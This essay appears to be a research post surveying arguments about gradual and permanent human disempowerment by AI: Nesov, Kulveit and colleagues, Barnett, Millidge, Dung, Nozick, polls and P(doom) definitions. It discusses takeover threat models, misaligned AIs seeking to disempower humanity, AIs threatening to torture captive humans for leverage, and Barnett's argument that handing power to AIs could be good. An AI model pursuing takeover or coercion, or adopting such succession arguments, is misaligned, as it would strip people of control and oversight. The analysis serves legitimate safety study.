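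Imagining lives in such detail may do harm. In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky worries that an AI modelling people closely enough might create conscious people inside its models. Helping Nadia work out what she wants might then mean making a thousand conscious versions of her grieve. Nesov suggests that a machine might only need to model some of a person's behaviour, as a language model can reason about a computer without simulating it exactly. That would do less harm, but the answer would be less reliable.

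It's also hard to say which lives to exclude. One reader imagined a superintelligence that finds you a spouse by having a driverless car bump into yours at the right moment, and thought this was mostly a fancier version of friends seating two single people together at dinner. The same reader asked why Nesov's argument doesn't count against all advice from other people, and what is lost when someone obeys a cult leader but could still change her mind. Nesov says that a strongly manipulated person is no longer present. That describes someone whose brain has been rewritten much better than someone whose car was bumped, and a benevolent machine would probably use methods like the bump.

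### People who forget how to decide

A commenter on *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* thought people would defer to the machines even if the machines manipulated no one, and would never develop the skills that free choice requires, such as controlling a short-term urge. Nadia might reach the age of two hundred without ever having made a hard decision.

Nesov replied that he was arguing against the idea that, in a world that keeps people around, they naturally stop being needed to arrange their own influence. He thinks the decisions people make in their hypothetical histories are enough to guide them towards using their influence well. Some of those histories contain no superintelligence to rely on, so the versions of Nadia in them would have had plenty of practice.

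This shows how a capable Nadia's decisions could still count, but it doesn't give the actual Nadia her skills back. If the machines follow the capable Nadias, they may have to refuse the actual one when she asks for the treatment, and tell her she doesn't really want it. Pettit objects to this sort of paternalism, in which a stronger party puts its own reading of your interests above yours. Nesov could answer that the reading is Nadia's own, but she would have to trust the machines about that.

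### Her choices and the world's

Knowing what Nadia would decide does not settle whether the world acts on it. Nesov says a superintelligence may ignore people, just as the physical world may send a giant asteroid. He also allows that people who keep their agency in his sense may still be permanently disempowered. So neither the construction nor the comparison with physics gives Nadia control over events, and the construction protects her choices about her own life only if the machines honour them.

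This could be extended to all eight billion people. Machines could consult everyone's hypothetical histories, combine what they decide about the galaxies, and carry out the result. Human decisions would then steer civilisation, in the sense that if people had been different, what happened to the galaxies would have been different too. But Nadia might learn that humanity had decided to leave Andromeda empty, and she would have no way to object. She would have the kind of control that a dead woman has over her house through her will. The hypothetical people might foresee this and decide that living people should have real votes, which would help as long as the machines kept counting them.

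Sparrow's objection applies here too. Gravity doesn't dominate anyone, because it can't choose to do anything else. Sparrow makes an exception for a machine that can't want to act against us, and a superintelligence that followed people's decisions as reliably as a stone falls would fit that exception. The comparison with physics is reassuring only if the machine is like that. A Mind that could stop honouring Nadia's choices is still her master, even while it honours them.

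### What people tell pollsters

Pollsters have asked about parts of this future, but in none of the surveys below did they ask whether people would accept good lives under the permanent rule of machines. Tegmark (2017) came fairly close in *Superintelligence survey*, an online survey accompanying his book about AI, where he asked, "If superintelligence arrives, who should be in control?" It had drawn 14,866 responses when he published the first results. Anyone who found the website could answer, so the responses can't be taken to represent any wider public. The question also leaves open whether the machines would be kind.

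In Rasmussen Reports' *(POLL) 41% of young voters say they’d give AI government power* (2025), 41% of likely US voters aged 18 to 39 supported taking power away from most human lawmakers and giving it to an advanced AI that would control most public policy decisions. 21% of those polled supported the idea strongly, and 49% opposed it.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) polled 1,007 likely US voters online in June 2026. It found that 86% agreed the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, while 6% disagreed. Among voters aged 18 to 34, 74% agreed. The agreement figures may be a little high, because people tend to agree with poll statements. The two polls don't necessarily conflict. A young voter might be happy to let a machine make policy as long as people could turn it off. That is close to Sparrow's condition for a government that leaves its citizens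 free, though he thinks a superintelligence would never meet it.

Many people hesitate at the idea of robots doing all the work, even when nobody mentions machine rulers. *my hobby running deranged surveys* describes unusual questions put to Americans through a paid online polling service. One asked whether the world would be better if everyone could work on whatever they liked, for as long as they liked, and live well while robots did the rest. Only 51% were in favour, and 25% were opposed. When the goods appeared by magic instead, support fell to 38%. One commenter suspected that people distrust anything that sounds too good to be true, and another suspected that many get their sense of meaning from work. Only 6% thought building superintelligence was a good idea, but 66% said they would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth when promised they could change their minds at any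 time.

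## People lose influence step by step but stay well off

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could hand over the economy, culture and the state to AIs through a long series of decisions that each look sensible. In their account, the AIs don't have to conspire or rebel, and may do just what their owners ask. Many people could be richer at the end than at the start, so it isn't obvious that the result would be a disaster.

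### Why institutions have looked after people

Kulveit and colleagues think governments and markets serve people fairly well at present for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need human work and thought, so even a selfish ruler has to keep people alive and willing to work. The second reason is easy to miss because every society so far has depended on people in this way.

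In a hypothetical country of ten million people, the government depends on taxes on wages and shopping. A nurses' strike closes the hospitals, and the treasury runs short when young people emigrate, so the government has a reason to keep the schools open even if ministers don't care about the citizens. Then firms replace their staff with AI because their competitors are doing it, and sell more and more to other firms run by AI. Thirty years later, most of the tax comes from a few dozen data centres, and machines do most of the policing. People still vote under the same constitution, but a strike no longer closes anything, and the machines have no relatives among the strikers, as human officers might, to make them reluctant to act. Ministers also have a financial reason to choose a power station, which supports the data centres, over a university.

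Kulveit and colleagues see something similar in rentier states, which get much of their income from oil or minerals and so depend less on their citizens' work. Mowshowitz doubts that the link between taxes and votes matters so much. He thinks people's real leverage is their ability to rebel or refuse to work, and he expects machines to take that away too. Losing leverage doesn't always make people poor. Some Gulf monarchies give their citizens free schooling and health care but very little say in government.

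The state may not protect people who lose their jobs to AI, and public opinion may not force it to. Companies that gain from replacing people can spend part of the gain on lobbying and on winning over the public, and looser rules then bring them further gains. Governments could use AI to shape what people believe, which would make it harder for people to organise. An employer or country that refuses to replace people with AI loses ground to its rivals.

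Culture is the least obvious part of the argument. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, accepts that until now, any culture that stopped people from working would have ruined the society that adopted it, but that once machines do the work, an ideology that is terrible for people could spread without making anyone poorer. It adds that people would still be the customers, and that if some let AI exploit their weaknesses, they would visibly do badly and others would copy the people who were flourishing.

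Douglas and Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, have since helped to measure how AI affects individual users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for cases in which Claude risked distorting people's picture of reality or leading them to judge or act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, though the rate was much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Disempowerment patterns*, says that when people bring such personal matters to AI, its influence is helpful in the vast majority of cases. These figures are mildly reassuring about individuals, but they hardly test the larger argument, because a country could hand its courts and budget to machines without an AI misleading any of its citizens.

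### Whether people would resist

People might notice their loss of influence and stop it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes the paper's scenario for having every feedback loop push in the same direction. He expects protest, counter-movements and open conflict, and thinks these could slow, reverse or redirect the process. Much of this could happen before the most powerful AI exists, because people who expect AI to take over might disrupt politics well before it could do so. Similarly, customers who expect their bank to fail can make it fail by rushing to withdraw their money.

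Jedlička is probably right that a smooth slide is unlikely, given how people have reacted to much smaller changes. But conflict could still end badly for most people, since the side that used AI most ruthlessly might win. People would also have to resist early enough, because a strike is only a threat while someone needs the strikers. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), by Subramanyam Sahoo, describes how the chance to resist could run out. People are slower than AI, so institutions delegate more to it, people lose the skills they no longer use, and taking the work back becomes harder each year. Our country of ten million could vote to restore human tax inspectors and find that nobody under sixty knew how to do the job.

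### What the paper means by disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues consider people disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They distinguish a relative loss, in which people keep high living standards while their share of influence shrinks, from an absolute one, in which people may struggle even to feed themselves. They call severe enough disempowerment an existential catastrophe because it would be global and permanent, and because human flourishing takes a lot of resources, so the loss could plausibly end in extinction or something like it.

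That reason applies much better to the absolute loss. A woman with a house, a garden and an excellent doctor can command resources in the everyday sense, even if she influences nothing beyond her street. If she and everyone like her could count on living that way forever, humanity would not go extinct. Anyone who still called her future a catastrophe would need another argument, such as Nesov's about limits on growth or MacAskill's about wasted value. So it matters a great deal whether a relative loss tends to turn into an absolute one.

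*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the existential danger as the permanent loss of people's means to challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. The definition doesn't mention living standards, and it doesn't require people to supervise every action or understand every machine. On this definition, a country can delegate nearly all its government without losing anything essential, provided it could take the work back. This seems to me the better definition for a gradual loss of influence, because it distinguishes delegating work for convenience from giving up control for good. It would be hard to apply, though, because citizens who haven't overruled a machine in forty years may not know whether they still can.

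### Aristocrats after the industrial revolution

Barnett thinks peaceful disempowerment could be good. Commenting on Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, he compares humanity to the aristocracy, which lost influence because of the industrial revolution. Few people regret that loss. Individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off, because the economy was growing and one group could gain without another losing. Some became industrialists. Most people weren't aristocrats, and they largely gained.

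In his comparison, AIs take the place of everyone who wasn't an aristocrat. He thinks they may be beings whose interests count, and that it would be better to draw a moral boundary between minds that can feel and minds that can't than between biological and silicon minds. Most of us are glad when children grow up and lawfully pursue their own aims, and he would extend this attitude to AIs. He also suggests that people could copy themselves into computers and join the AIs. He admits that his view is extremely unpopular but expects it to become less so.

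The analogy works best for Britain. French and Russian aristocrats lost much more than influence, because the people who took power from them did not want to leave them in peace. Even in Britain, the new rulers were human and shared many of the aristocrats' needs. Factory owners also needed clean water and safe streets, and laws against burglary protected both groups. AIs would share few of these needs and could exist without farmland or breathable air, so the British case is weak evidence about what would happen if power passed to them.

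Barnett's appeal to the interests of AIs doesn't depend on the analogy and is harder to answer. If the AIs that gained from human decline had rich and happy lives, anyone who counts all minds equally would have to weigh those lives, and there could be a great many of them. That might justify sharing power with AIs, but it wouldn't show that people have to give up nearly all of it. The argument also depends on which AIs prevail, and market competition selects for profit, whether or not the AIs have good lives.

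### People who never had much influence

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, grants that gradual disempowerment would be very bad for humanity as a whole, but he argues that nearly every individual is already disempowered. If a bus driver in Leeds quit, for example, someone much like her would take the job. Her shopping doesn't affect prices, her vote has never decided an election, and nobody asked her whether she wanted smartphones. She is still reasonably happy because of her family, her friends and her garden. Millidge asks why she should mind if AIs do the scientific research she never took part in, or if they replace officials who already ignore her letters. She may well get better medicine as a result. He thinks even moderately aligned AI could govern better than people do.

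The economist Tyler Cowen raised a similar objection to the paper, asking when humans were ever in control. Mowshowitz answered that no single body was in charge, but that human preferences, very unequally weighted, have done the most to shape what happens. Human institutions constantly fail people, but when they fail badly enough, people can change or replace them, because nothing works without people.

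The bus driver's powerlessness among other humans differs from humanity's powerlessness. She has no say over cancer research, but the researchers want cures too because they can also get cancer. The soldiers who would have to fire on her street have families on similar streets. Her own vote decides nothing, but she votes alongside millions of others who together have a lot of influence. If machines took over the research, the army and the government, she would lose most of what had protected her, though she might notice no change for years.

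How much she loses depends on how well those protections worked before. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that Kulveit and colleagues' whole framework depends on present institutions being aligned with people well enough for their mistakes to get corrected. If Kulveit and colleagues overrate that alignment, the rest of their argument needs re-examining. If her government has ignored or robbed her family for three generations, Millidge's description is closer to the truth, and she might reasonably prefer the machines. But her grandchildren, who could have overthrown the old government, might not be able to overthrow the new one.

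### Whether owners stay rich

People could also live on what they own. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, and wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. Wages can hold steady even as that share falls. If workers earn 60% of all income today and the economy grows a thousandfold while their pay stays the same, their share drops to 0.06% but they are no poorer.

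Nearly everything else would go to whoever owns the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AIs earn no wages, all income is capital income, which goes to humans by default. If AIs do earn wages, competition may drive their pay down to the cost of running them, because they are so easy to copy. Governments could also tax them at over 50%. The piece therefore expects power to concentrate among a few people rather than pass out of human control altogether. Its guess is that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

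That would do little for people without shares. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI which replaces labour gives society less reason to care about people and makes those who already hold power harder to dislodge. Under Bales's definition, this wouldn't count as disenfranchisement, because some humans would still be in control. One commenter on Mowshowitz's essay said that humanity's potential would technically be fulfilled even if a billionaire took over the Earth and killed almost everyone who disagreed with him. Another reader found this disgusting. I think the second reader has noticed a fault in any definition that depends only on whether some human is in charge.

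In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Millidge argues that owning capital would not keep humanity in control. But he thinks individual owners and their descendants could live well for a long time, as many descendants of aristocrats still do. Barnett makes much the same case using pensioners, who earn no wages and live comfortably on savings and benefits. A reader, Ian Turner, asked him whether this assumes that people invest as well as AIs do, since otherwise the AIs would eventually own everything.

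People's share of wealth could shrink even if they invested as skillfully as AIs. Suppose people and AIs each own half the world's wealth and both earn 10% a year on it. The AIs reinvest all their income, while people spend a fifth of theirs, so people's wealth grows by 8% a year. After about 250 years, people own only 1% of the total, though they are over 200 million times as rich as when they started. They have lost only relative to the AIs, and most people would gladly accept that outcome.

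The outcome is worse if people need something that AIs also want and nobody can make more of. If the price of land keeps pace with total wealth, people who could once have bought half the Earth's land can now afford 1% of it. For eight billion people, that is less than 200 square metres each, too little to grow a person's food by present methods. One of the paper's authors compared us to monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some humans argue earnestly for the monkeys, but others keep bidding for the forest. Even monkeys that own investments eventually have to sell their land, and then rent uses up their money. Cheap food from factories, or land elsewhere in the Solar System, might prevent this for people, so relative loss won't necessarily become absolute loss, but the example shows that it could without theft or malice.

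All this assumes that people keep what they own. Barnett argued that they could, because each of us is already helpless against the rest of humanity combined and the law protects us anyway. That's true, but the judges and police officers who enforce the law own houses too, and want to live where nobody seizes them. Turner replied by asking whether chimpanzees could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their forests. Kulveit and colleagues cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on the danger that people would become too weak to keep their property. One of Kulveit's group, replying to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, added that property rights are less secure than people in Britain or the United States tend to think, and that it's hard to buy a share of the whole economy while technology is transforming it. Kulveit's *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*,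 from February 2026, accuses economists of changing one or two numbers in their models and leaving the structure of society as it was.

Millidge gives AIs two reasons to respect property. They would start out inside the human economy, where it's a convenient rule for everyone, and once people owned a negligible share there would be little to gain by taking it. They might also be kind, and kindness on this scale doesn't take much. Rich countries spend roughly 30% of their income on welfare and 0.1% on foreign aid, and a billionth of the stars would be plenty for people. (He reckons this at hundreds of galaxies, counting everything in the observable universe. Of the four billion galaxies within reach, it would be about four.)

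Intense competition could slowly eliminate even so small a gift. An AI that rules alone can be generous at no risk, but one with a thousand rivals may lose to them if it gives resources away. Millidge thinks AIs might avoid such a race because they could copy themselves almost without error, leaving little variation for evolution to act on, and because the distances between stars would make an owner hard to attack. That may well be the eventual outcome, but people would first have to get through the decades when all the AIs were crowded around one star.

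### One per cent of the world's income

The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. He thinks it will be possible to build AI capable of this by then, and that someone will build it if they can. Because alignment is hard and many groups may build such systems, he expects some of them to be misaligned. He thinks these systems will try to disempower humanity because doing so would help them achieve many misaligned goals.

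Barnett objected that Dung's "disempowerment" covers two very different futures. In one, people receive less than 1% of the world's income but have a high standard of living, and the AIs generally treat them well. In the other, people live in permanent poverty and oppression. Barnett thinks the first is more or less the default result of AI and would be all right. An argument that shows only that one of the two will happen doesn't show that the outcome will be as bad as the second.

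Dung conceded that he could have been clearer and said that he mostly meant the second, perpetual oppression or extinction. He thought both conclusions were important, despite the ethical difference between them. He added that the ambiguity affects only his claim that misaligned AIs will try to disempower us, not his claims about what people will build. Someone who expects AIs to compromise with people should find the 1% future much more likely than the oppressive one.

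Barnett expects AIs and people to compromise, because wars usually waste more than they gain. Another commenter replied that economists still don't agree on why wars happen. In the commenter's example, the AIs think they have a 99% chance of winning a war, while people put their own chance at 50%. Neither side will accept less than it expects to get by fighting, so their demands add up to 149% of everything there is. Barnett granted that such a war is plausible, perhaps more than 10% likely, but he doesn't think it's the default outcome.

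His 1% figure is still too vague to show whether people are disempowered. In an economy a thousand times the size of ours, 1% would make the average person ten times richer than today, but ten thousand families could have all of it while everyone else had nothing. A definition therefore has to say how the income is divided. It also has to say whether the AIs could cancel the payments next year, because income that can be withdrawn at will is worth less than the same sum guaranteed by right. Finally, it has to say whether people could ever win back a larger share or a say in how things are run, so that it distinguishes a loss that lasts a century from a permanent one.

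It should also define who counts as human. If half of humanity took Barnett's suggestion and moved into computers, biological people's income might fall to almost nothing while originally-human minds stayed rich and influential. Dung's and Nesov's worries would then both seem misplaced, regardless of the income figures.

### Planning for a future that people don't control

Mowshowitz agrees with the paper and thinks its case is even stronger than its authors claim. He divides the problem into two phases. In the first, people have to make AI do what its users intend and prevent catastrophic misuse. In the second, they have to stop competition from taking control away from them anyway. Firms and governments that let AI act on its own will beat those that keep stopping to ask a human. (Kulveit warns against reading the phases as a timetable, since competition is already getting in the way of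 alignment.)

If people can't keep control, Mowshowitz would rather they planned the handover than drifted into it. They might choose which AIs inherit the world and what those AIs care about. He doesn't think such a succession has to mean doom, but he hasn't yet seen a proposal for one that had much chance of avoiding human extinction. He also doesn't trust rival AIs to protect people by checking one another, because checks and balances between humans don't keep monkeys alive. One of his readers suggested that people might live like housecats, mostly cared for but unable to follow what the creatures around them are doing. The same reader also imagined some people becoming far more capable, on the condition that the more capable they became, the more they cared about those less capable. That arrangement would come closer to passing Nesov's test, but someone would have to enforce the condition.

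*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more optimistic about handing decisions to AI. It argues that people are selfish and often incompetent, and compares letting them make big decisions with letting a ten-year-old do so. If AI is well aligned, it could be a grave mistake to keep it from deciding. The paper also predicts that people will see the danger coming and ask honest, very capable AIs what to do about it. One reply to this kind of hope imagines someone asking an AI for that help. The AI politely confirms that they are losing their influence and would have to reform the government drastically to keep it. It then says it can't help them destabilise the government because that would be illegal, and offers mental health advice.

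The disagreement is partly about what good advisers can do for a whole society. One commenter argued that an AI that stays open to correction makes its user stronger, like a pair of artificial legs, while an independent AI carries its user around, like a sedan chair. Correctable AIs would surely help each person get more of what that person wants, but one of the paper's authors doubts that this is enough. He gives the example of several small states in an arms race, each with a brilliant and loyal AI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race, or they might compete to make threats that they can't take back. He says he isn't certain which, and that his view depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together.

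If it turns out to be harder, people may find out too late. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher known as Davidad, who thought that an irrecoverable loss of control might be one to five years away and extinction ten to twenty years away. People could be comfortable for most of the time in between, and if new medicines and free services arrived every month, it would be difficult to persuade them that anything had gone wrong.

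## One future can contain both

A gradual loss of influence could affect people unequally. Some might upload their minds to computers and keep up with the machines, while others lived comfortably on savings and still others never got the chance to do either. A single label for that civilisation would hide these differences.

Few writers say directly that eutopia and disempowerment can coexist. Nesov comes closest in *Levels of Doom*, where he remarks that not everyone will think disempowerment avoidable "even in a good future". He also wants people who grow and people who stay biological to share one world, but he counts both as living in eutopia. None of these writers asks separately about a person, a community and humanity as a whole. The three-level analysis below extends their tests in a way they might not accept.

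### Three groups

Suppose that ten thousand years from now, eight billion people who were born human are still alive. Marta, who kept growing, and 399 others have caught up with the largest AIs. These 400 people, together with artificial minds they are glad to have as heirs, run 90% of the reachable galaxies. AIs with no such tie to humanity run the rest.

Idris, who still keeps bees, belongs to a community of six billion people who chose to stay biological and who own one galaxy under a permanent guarantee. Anyone there may leave and take a share of the galaxy. Nearly all the other two billion people, including Wen, live on worlds owned by an AI that likes people the way they are. It gives them excellent doctors and long lives, but it will never let them grow or leave.

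| | A typical member | The community as a body |
|---|---|---|
| **Marta's group** | Can keep growing | Helps to steer civilisation |
| **Idris's group** | Can leave and grow | Runs its own galaxy, with no say outside it and no claim to more |
| **Wen's group** | Can never grow | Has no say even over its own rules |

The verdict on Idris's group differs between the first two levels. As a community, it has permanently accepted a tiny share of the galaxies and has no influence on the rest, which looks a lot like permanent disempowerment. But none of its members is disempowered, because each can leave. The opposite could happen to Wen's group. If the AI gave it a thousand galaxies and a vote on every large decision but still forbade its members to grow, the community would have a great deal of influence, but Wen would be as stuck as before.

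Humanity as a whole fares well. The future of humanity, in Nesov's sense, has lost only a tenth of the galaxies, which would probably count as slight disempowerment on his scale. By Bales's definition, humanity still has its say, provided that Marta counts as human. But a quarter of all living people are in a position that Nesov ranks below permanent disempowerment.

It isn't obvious how to combine these verdicts into one. Nesov's growth test seems to require that everyone who wants to grow be able to, in which case the whole future fails because of Wen's group. But he doesn't say whether it would also fail if only one person were refused the chance to grow. Someone who adds up value, as MacAskill does, might conclude that two billion comfortable people barely affect the total across four billion inhabited galaxies.

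### Staying small by choice

A visitor to Idris's valley and then to Wen's would see the same hives and clinics, and would hear in both that nobody there had grown for thousands of years. The valleys differ in what happens to a person who asks to leave, and the visitor would miss this difference if nobody asked during the visit.

The freedom to leave is central to the society that the American philosopher Nozick (1974) calls a framework for utopia in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He does not believe that one kind of community could be best for Buddha, Elizabeth Taylor, Wittgenstein and the baseball manager Casey Stengel. He therefore argues that people should be free to found, join and leave communities, and that nobody may force a vision of the good life on anyone else. A community can be as strict as it likes with its own members, and people who don't want to experiment are "free to stagnate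 if they wish".

That would suit Idris. The islanders who regard enhancement as a kind of death would also get something, because they could ban it forever on land they own jointly, as long as a grandchild who wanted to grow could do so elsewhere.

The fact that people stay in a community is weak evidence that they like it. In *The framework for utopia*, Bader explains that Nozick's model treats a community as utopian if none of its members can imagine another lasting community they would rather belong to. In the model, people can move without difficulty or expense, and nobody can stop them. Real people may stay because someone threatens them or because moving is too difficult or expensive, so Bader counts a community as utopian only if its members would still stay without those obstacles.

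By that standard, even Idris's community might not qualify. If he grew to the size of a star, he would probably lose his marriage, and his friends might find him hard to talk to. Nobody created these obstacles, but they may be why he stays. It seems fairer to blame a community's rulers only for obstacles they created or could easily remove.

Rulers can also block an option without forbidding it. In one of Nozick's examples, members of a certain group may legally hold a job, but everyone is forbidden to teach them the skills for it. Wen's AI could likewise repeal its ban on growth but forbid anyone to supply the equipment. Or it could raise children who had never heard that growth was possible. Nozick thinks children must somehow learn what alternatives exist, though he concedes that parents may not want them to hear about a community of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away.

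The visitor would do better to look for people who have left. If one in a thousand of Idris's neighbours leaves to grow each century, the rest are probably staying by choice. But something is probably stopping Wen's two billion neighbours if none of them has ever left.

### Guests in a larger civilisation

Idris and Wen each live in a particular place, but if AIs hosted humanity on a small part of their computing, people would have no territory. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* and the discussion under it, Nesov expects that governing people and keeping them harmless would use only a fraction of the computing the AIs allotted to humanity.

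A superintelligence this powerful could still leave people's decisions to them. Nesov argues that it can adopt non-coercion as one of its aims. It would then let some things persist and keep some autonomy because they already existed, even if it could make something better from the same matter. It might also leave people some problems to solve for themselves.

Without territory, the border between groups would be a limit on how much computing each person may use. Marta and Wen could live on the same street while only one of them was free to grow. Leaving would also mean less than it does in Nozick's framework, because the same host would run any community Wen moved to.

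A fixed allotment would also bring the groups into conflict. Suppose humanity's share is equivalent to a thousand stars, and each of the largest minds needs one. Marta's 400 would use 400 stars, leaving 600 for everybody else. Humanity would be strongly disempowered on Nesov's scale, though 400 of its members would be as large as any mind. But if another 600 people grew that large, nothing would be left for Idris. So the community would have to limit either how many people grow or how much it guarantees to those who don't. Nesov wants both free growth and reasonable provision for people who don't grow, and humanity can promise both to everyone only if its share is large.

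### Early AIs and rival AIs

Superintelligences built from scratch could overtake Nesov's early AIs as well as people. If nobody had worked out how to make these superintelligences care about weaker minds, they could push aside the early AIs along with humanity.

This gives early AIs a reason to work with people. In one answer in *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, they realise that they can't align their own successors, and work honestly with humans on a solution acceptable to both. Traders gave this answer a 1.2% probability. Nesov thinks such AIs might enforce a pause that could last for decades. He warns that they might come into conflict with people during the pause, while neither side had an overwhelming advantage, and that the AIs' speed and ease of copying would favour them.

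If the pause failed and the newcomers looked after everyone but let only humans grow, people would pass Nesov's growth test, while the machines that once ran their hospitals would be in Wen's position. Whether humanity as a whole had lost anything would depend partly on whether people saw those machines as their heirs. Conscious digital workers whose owners never let them grow would be a similarly disempowered group, but humans would be the ones limiting them.

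Traders in the same market also considered a balance among many AIs in which no faction may become too powerful. That rule is a ceiling, but it would bind AIs as well as people. Nesov objects to a ceiling that is lower for people, so the balance could satisfy him. Even if humanity had a big share, though, ten families could control the human faction and keep two billion others as small as Wen.

### Dividing the galaxies by agreement

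Groups that want different futures could also bargain over resources. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) suggests that competitors with different values may each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until one side takes everything. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill consider what such a bargain could look like across galaxies. They expect people to become very different from one another once they can alter themselves. Some might stay basically human, some might enhance their bodies, and others might move into computers and take on any of a million forms.

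In the essay's main example, most people want a common-sense utopia, and a smaller group wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other reachable galaxy. The second group gives up about one galaxy in four billion, and the first gives up galaxies it had little use for, so each gets almost everything it wanted. Superintelligence might make contracts that nobody could break, which would help because people can't otherwise enforce a promise made by something much stronger.

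*Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* raises the possibility of a trade between people with two different views. The first view is that a future in which AI successors make the decisions seems empty, even if they behave well. The second is that a great future has to be radically different from humanity today, perhaps with different kinds of beings in it. Both sides could get most of what they want if people with the first view would be satisfied with a large human region, but no division will satisfy them if they object to AIs ruling anywhere. *The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) takes division further, with a separate utopia for each individual.

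Bargaining works badly when two groups both want every galaxy but have different plans for them. The Forethought essay compares such groups to two believers who agree that worship matters but worship different gods. If the groups split the galaxies equally, each sees half the possible value realised, far below the 90% that Moorhouse and MacAskill require for eutopia.

Bargaining also does little for people with nothing to offer, such as Wen, who owns nothing her AI wants. Somebody else could bargain for her, as people today can buy a caged bird to release it. Marta could offer the AI a few galaxies to let two billion people go. The AI might well accept, since it gets little from keeping them small.

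But the offer would also tell the AI how much Marta cares about them. It could threaten to torture them unless she handed over more, and she might then regret having revealed that they mattered to her. In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider threats a serious danger to this whole approach. If bad things count for much more than good ones, threats carried out with even a small fraction of all resources could destroy most of the future's value. They aren't sure that all the parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented this, or that such a system would last.

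Voting could go wrong too. Idris's six billion neighbours far outnumber Marta's group, and under majority rule they could ban growth for everyone because they have no use for it themselves. Marta would then be in Wen's position, except that humans would have put her there.

The date of the bargain also matters. According to the essay, people may be easy to satisfy today, when a modest amount would buy most of what they want, but once they are very rich, some may value each additional galaxy as much as the last. If Idris's community signed in the first century, it might gladly accept one galaxy, while its descendants might want a thousand. The contract that protects them from the AIs would also hold them to their ancestors' choice to stay small. Those who wanted the community to grow could not change that, though each of them could still leave with a share.

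### Who guards the borders

Nozick's framework needs a central authority that stops communities from invading one another, settles their disputes and protects each person's right to leave. Nozick would not allow Wen's situation, and the authority would have to get her out. Bader defines a framework as a *meta-utopia* only if every community in it is a utopia for its members, so one community like Wen's would disqualify the whole framework.

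To free Wen, the authority would need to be stronger than the AI that keeps her. In this future, only other AIs or minds like Marta could be that strong. Nozick asks how to make sure such an authority does only its job, but leaves the answer to the existing literature on federations and checks and balances. That literature is about human officials, whom other humans can arrest. Idris could not arrest Marta, just as he could not arrest a Mind in the Culture, so Sparrow's complaint about kind masters applies to her too. She might be easier to trust because she was once human, but ten thousand years of growth may have changed her a great deal.

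The authority would also have to decide what people may take with them when they leave. Nozick raises this question about someone whose community paid for his education on the understanding that he would use it at home. The question is much more important for people who want to grow, because growing requires matter. If Idris's galaxy has 100 billion stars, his share is more than sixteen of them, and he could leave with them and become as large as Marta. If the community owned the stars jointly and let nobody take any, he would have the right to leave but could not grow unless someone outside gave him a star.

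The hardest case for the authority may be someone who gives up the right to leave. Nozick believes a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery, and he accepts that people may permanently bind themselves, but not others. If everyone did so, he says, the framework would start working again when the next generation came of age. That helps somewhat where people live for eighty years, but Idris might be thirty when he signs away his right to grow, to please his neighbours, and still be alive ten thousand years later. Under Nozick's rule, he would still be small by choice. Nesov's test lets people stay small for as long as they choose, but if Idris had begged for centuries to be let out, it's hard to see how he would still be choosing to stay small.

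## What the line does to probability estimates

Nesov gave rough probabilities for long-run outcomes in the discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. He gave perhaps 2% to eutopia, in which humanity gets a significant part of the cosmic endowment. He gave 20% to extinction and 1% to fates worse than disempowerment, in which AIs warp people's lives in ways those people would reject on reflection. He gave no figure for permanent disempowerment, but the other three leave 77% for it.

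The P(doom) in this forecast depends on which outcomes count as doom:

| What counts as doom | Percentage points | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | 20 | 20% |
| Extinction or a fate worse than disempowerment | 20 + 1 | 21% |
| Those two, or strong disempowerment | 21 + the strong part of 77 | 21–98% |
| Any existential catastrophe | 20 + 1 + 77 | 98% |

The third row is a range because Nesov didn't say how much of the 77% is strong disempowerment, in which humanity gets only a trivial share. Strong disempowerment is probably most of the 77%, since he expects AIs that spare people to be stingy. If it is nine-tenths, the third row comes to 90%. The last row would fall a little if some of the 77% were too slight a loss to count as drastic. Nesov's probability of doom could correctly be reported as 20% or 98%, depending on which outcomes count as doom.

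Nesov has this gap in mind when he says that a P(doom) of 10–20% can go together with a 90–98% probability of existential catastrophe. An optimist who says 15% may mean only extinction. If she thinks AIs that let people live will keep nearly everything, and gives humanity only a 5% chance of a large share, her probability of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense is 95%, though she may never have added it up. Another optimist who says 15% may expect people and AIs to split the galaxies evenly. A reader who sees only the 15% can't tell which view it reflects. Barnett is closer to the first optimist, since he thinks people will probably live well on less than 1% of the world's income and isn't much troubled by it.

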